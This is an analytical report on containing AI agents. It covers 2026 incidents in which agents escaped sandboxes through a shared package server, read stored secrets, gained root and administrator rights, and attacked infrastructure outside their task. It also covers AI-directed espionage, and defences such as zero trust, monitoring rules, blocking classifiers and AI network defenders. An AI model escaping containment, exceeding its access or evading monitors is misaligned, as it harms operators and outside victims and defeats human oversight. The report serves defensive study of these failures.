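A Russian espionage group is a closer successor to GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls it GTG-20006 and describes the evidence as consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators directed AI to run commands on victims' systems, collect credentials and move laterally. At a North African government technology authority,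 the group used stolen VPN credentials to take over the central account server, then copied more than 300,000 national identity records.

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. That answers part of the criticism of the 2025 report, but only Anthropic can check how much of the work its models did. The same report describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. The intruders at Hugging Face took up to 13 hours to move from one worker to several clusters, but the two networks may have been too different to compare directly.

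By December, such attacks were no longer rare. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns of largely automated campaigns since at least October, and lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs that an agent is responsible. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The warning gives no figures on how often the agents crossed between segments.

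### Targets, boundaries and defenders

| Case | Who chose the target | Boundary inside the network | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's platform | AISI's staff | Isolation between users, which failed | Monitoring was on, with no reported attempt to stop the agents |
| University network | The researchers | 12 subnets, with VPN access provided | IT staff let flagged actions through |
| GTG-1002 | The operators | Not published | Anthropic banned the accounts; victims' responses not published |
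| Monterrey water utility | The attacker, though Claude picked out the control-system server | A password-protected server, which held | No response reported |

People chose the organisation to attack in every case, but the models made many of the choices about which system to try next inside the network, which are more relevant to a contained agent. In the clearest example, the Monterrey case, Claude picked out a target that its user had not thought of.

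Of the four cases, only AISI's exercise documents an agent crossing a boundary meant to isolate it, and only the Monterrey case documents an agent failing to cross a boundary. GTG-1002 is the best known, but it can't be counted as either until someone publishes how the victims' networks were divided.

None of these cases tests an agent against defenders who knew about the attack and were free to stop it. Hugging Face's response in July is still better evidence on that point, though limited. Check Point Research observes that all the operations in its digest came to light through attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring, and none through the victims' own controls. The digest probably understates how often victims stop such attacks, because a company that blocks an intruder early may never learn that it was an agent. Unlike these victims, someone who runs a contained agent knows that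 it is there and can record every command it runs.

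## Which defences held and what the laboratories changed

An organisation that runs a contained agent can decide in advance what the agent may connect to, which credentials it holds and who can stop it. The events of 2026 tested most of the standard controls of this kind, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed their defences afterwards.

### Zero trust and small segments

The usual definitions of zero trust come from US government guidance. In NIST's description, an organisation assumes its network is already compromised, decides on each access request separately, and grants only the privileges the task needs. Being on the internal network does not make a machine trusted. Access covers one resource for one session, and logging in to one resource does not give access to another.

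In NIST's model, one component decides on each request and another, the policy enforcement point, opens or refuses the connection. The area behind the enforcement point is an "implicit trust zone", where nothing is checked again. NIST compares it to the gate area of an airport, where passengers mix freely after one security check. The enforcement point can't control what happens inside the zone, so NIST advises making each zone as small as possible. OpenAI's package server created a very large zone, because many sandboxes used the same login and could read what the others had left on the server.

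CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) applies the idea to network segments. Small segments limit how far an intruder can get and make traffic easier to monitor, but CISA warns that they do not replace other defences. It recommends converting a network in stages: choose some resources, identify their dependencies, choose the rules, then test and deploy them. For agents, identifying the dependencies is probably the most valuable step. A planner who lists a sandbox's dependencies will find the package server and can then check what that server can reach.

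Under zero trust, an insider with valid credentials can still reach everything those credentials allow, as SecurityWeek points out. The same limit applies to a contained agent, which is an insider with valid credentials from the start.

### How each defence performed

| Defence | Where it held | Where it failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Denying outbound connections by default | OpenAI's controls stopped an agent that had taken over its virtual machine | The same agent got out through the package server |
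| Small segments | CISA's red team never reached the industrial network | One VPN key put 181 Hugging Face devices within reach |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Agents lost access when Hugging Face's credentials stopped working | Many OpenAI sandboxes shared one login |
| Least privilege | A Hugging Face cluster refused one agent's requests for secrets | A management account there had unrestricted rights by mistake |
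| Virtual-machine isolation | OpenAI describes no agent breaking out of a virtual machine | Two agents took over the virtual machine around their container |
| Monitoring that can stop a run | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of an alert | OpenAI let a run continue after an alert in June |

Most of these defences worked at some point against agents that had already got past another barrier. The defences failed to contain the agents because another route was open, so the table is better evidence for combining defences than for ranking them.

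The evidence for short-lived credentials is the weakest. On 9 July, OpenAI's rebuilt package server issued tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in. A shorter lifetime would have helped little, because an agent could have asked for another token. Limited rights helped for a while. According to OpenAI, the agents' later attempts to gain administrator rights failed until 13 July, when they exploited a different flaw.

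### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring every workload in the affected research environment to run in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine. At first it denied these machines all outbound connections. It also cut off their access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment. These measures were much stronger than the repairs of early July, which had left the server in place. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

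The permanent design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. They can use only a service that provides cached web content. Two separate sets of network controls surround them, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster.

OpenAI lists all of this under "Changes made", but some of it was unfinished in August. OpenAI was still narrowing outbound access across its research clusters, isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes could reach, and developing a tool to halt tests across the company.

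OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when responders needed a reason to stop the run.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and if they then had another 30 minutes to decide, the new rule would have stopped the run by 13:03. The agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and gained root access on the server's host at 15:59, so a pause would have prevented both if staff had treated the alert as severe. Even so, agents can do a lot in an hour, since they averaged one action every 11 seconds at Hugging Face. OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically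 when nobody answers a page, and calls fully autonomous shutdown its end goal.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its internal hacking tests now use a classifier, a program that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can be much faster than OpenAI's rule because nobody has to decide first, but it works only if the classifier recognises the attempt. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, designed to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

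Much of Anthropic's network hardening came before the incidents. Starting in April, it set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These changes could not have helped in the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, because those took place in an outside firm's test environment.

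Anthropic has therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task is solvable and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. This last practice addresses the July incidents, in which the description of the environment was false.

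UK AISI was adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges. It already used them in its other tests.

| Organisation | In place by August 2026 | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Micro-VMs; package server removed; reasoning monitors and the 30-minute rule | Automatic shutdown; company-wide tool for halting tests; continuous attacks on its defences by its own agents |
| Anthropic | Blocking classifier; stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests; practices for outside testers | Repairs to misconfigured sandboxes; updated classifier for some training; controls on employees' use of less protected agents |
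| AISI | Internet access only with a specific justification | Network controls in ranges; live monitoring that can block actions; extra checks that tasks are solvable |

Almost everything in this table comes from the organisations' own accounts. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI but not the repairs OpenAI planned. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings and suggest changes, but it was a paid adviser. In August, Anthropic and AISI each said they intended to work with METR on an independent review.

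Anthropic also checked its own recent tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The result is encouraging, but it comes from automated monitors, and Anthropic's first automated search for incidents in July had missed a whole set of runs.

### Instructions that reduce attacks

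After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the brief, generic instructions that it uses for testing research models with the full instructions and harness of Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production set-up could cut such attacks to less than 1% of the baseline. (Its shorter summary describes a drop of more than 100 times, but attributes it to ChatGPT's harness.)

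This result is evidence about how the model behaves, not how well it is contained. The production instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, so fewer agents try to attack, but they don't close a connection or repair a flaw. An agent that tried anyway could get just as far. OpenAI gives no baseline rate or number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best case. The instructions and the harness changed together, so the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

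A hundredfold reduction may still leave too many attackers, because a single agent's discovery could spread to all the others on the message board. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. This is only an illustration, since the new test did not measure participation in that attack. Testers also remove many production safeguards when they want to measure a model's full ability, so this protection is least available in the most dangerous tests.

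OpenAI's auto-review system comes closer to containment, though it still depends on a model's judgement. A second model examines actions that need extra permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. In a retrospective test on records of the incident, OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The researchers are probably right, since OpenAI's agents kept finding unknown flaws in software that its staff had just repaired. Better behaviour alone won't prevent such incidents either, because training and instructions reduce the number of attempts but don't eliminate them. Containment is still needed to limit the damage from the attempts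 that remain.

### Adding AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could defend a network while another agent attacked it. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defenders ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own machines. The defenders could change firewall rules, stop programs, replace credentials and isolate machines.

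In the first set of tests, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags. The researchers tried one defender at an important junction, one on every machine, and a central defender with administrator rights everywhere.

| Network | No defender | One at a junction | One on every machine | One central defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 flags of 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 flags of 30 | 18 to 21 | 0 | 0 |

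The choice of defending model made almost no difference. A defender at one junction did little to stop the attacker, who could use other, equivalent entrances. The defenders that covered every machine succeeded mainly by setting firewalls to refuse connections by default. On the larger network, this made every server unreachable, presumably for legitimate users as well, and the scores did not count lost service. An administrator could have set up the same firewall rule, so the zero scores are better evidence for refusing connections by default than for the judgement of AI defenders.

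The second set used two more realistic ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company where three of the researchers work. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a network map, administrator credentials and access to the monitoring systems. The attacker had to discover the internal network for itself.

| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defender | alias2-mini defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
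| Two organisations | 16 machines in about 48 h, over several sessions | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

When the company network had no defender, the attacker used default or reused credentials and ordinary administrative tools, and exploited no software flaws. The Opus 4.6 defender slowed the attacker by replacing the domain's passwords, but it left the factory password on the monitoring system, whose logs had recorded the replacements. The attacker read a new administrator password in those logs and took over the domain. The alias2-mini defender replaced no domain passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine.

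The result for the two organisations is less decisive than it looks. The researchers ended the defended runs after less than seven hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress, whereas the undefended attacker had needed about 48 hours to take 16 machines. In its first session without a defender, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took only three machines. The range's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts, also provided most of the defence for alias2-mini, which had put firewall rules on the wrong machine.

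Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say attacker success fell to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out alias2-mini's failure on the company network and the results for defenders at a single junction, against whom the attacker still took 60–70% of the flags. Each defended condition in the second set also had only one run.

Some blocked attackers targeted the infrastructure that ran the range, including the defender's machine, until the researchers added explicit limits to the prompt. A central defender with administrator rights on every machine is a management system, and an agent that took it over would gain those rights.

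### Independent layers and shared services

The defender's new passwords depended on its monitoring system, so the two were not independent defences. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that each security objective needs several independent controls. The calculated protection from combining controls depends heavily on whether they are independent.

Suppose that an agent has to get past three controls, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

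0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand. Now suppose that all three rely on one shared service, which fails with probability s and takes all of them down with it. Each control also fails by itself with probability r when the service is working. To keep each control's total failure rate at 10%, r must satisfy s + (1 − s)r = 0.1. The probability that all three fail is then

s + (1 − s)r³.

| Failure rate of the shared service (s) | All three controls fail | Roughly |
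|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1 in 93 |
| 5% | 5.01% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Testing the controls one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each fails 10% of the time in every row. If the shared service fails 1% of the time, adding a fourth control that relies on it lowers the chance that all of them fail only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Without a shared service, a fourth control would make that failure ten times rarer.

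OpenAI's repairs in early July fit the lower rows of the table. They all protected the same package server, so another flaw in that server was enough to defeat them. The two sets of network controls in the new design should be more independent, as long as no single administrator account can change both. That condition matters because agents had gained administrator rights over a whole cluster on 19 July. OpenAI says it has added controls to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundaries.

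Even independent layers of defence can fail when many agents try to get past them. By the formula used earlier for credentials, a 0.1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success over 1,000 independent attempts. Stopping the run after the first few failures therefore reduces the risk more than the small chance per attempt suggests.

### Isolation and realistic testing

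Strict isolation cuts agents off from the packages and documentation they need for useful research, and a hacking test without internet access may understate what a real attacker could do. OpenAI and AISI had both allowed connections for reasons like these. OpenAI also paused some training to strengthen its defences and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says caused significant costs and delays.

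OpenAI's compromise is the cached web service. High-risk workloads can use it for specific purposes, and other research workloads may get live pages through it case by case. A service that fetches live pages must be connected to the internet, so unless OpenAI runs separate copies, high-risk sandboxes again have an indirect path to the internet, and containment depends on the service refusing their requests for live pages. A cache that a separate system fills in advance would avoid this, but agents could only get pages that had already been included.

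Anthropic allows exceptions to its ban on internet access for outside tests of unreleased models, but first works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope. Monitoring is therefore the main defence in the tests with the weakest barrier. UK AISI hopes that fine-grained controls will preserve realism, but a list of permitted sites would not be enough, because agents have good reason to download tools from GitHub, where the most serious attack in AISI's tests took place. The controls would have to let agents download code while preventing them from posting anything or creating accounts.

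Anthropic and AISI simulated the outside world in their later experiments, which puts no real outsiders at risk. But newer models often recognise the simulation, so it is less useful for measuring how a model behaves when it believes the consequences are real.
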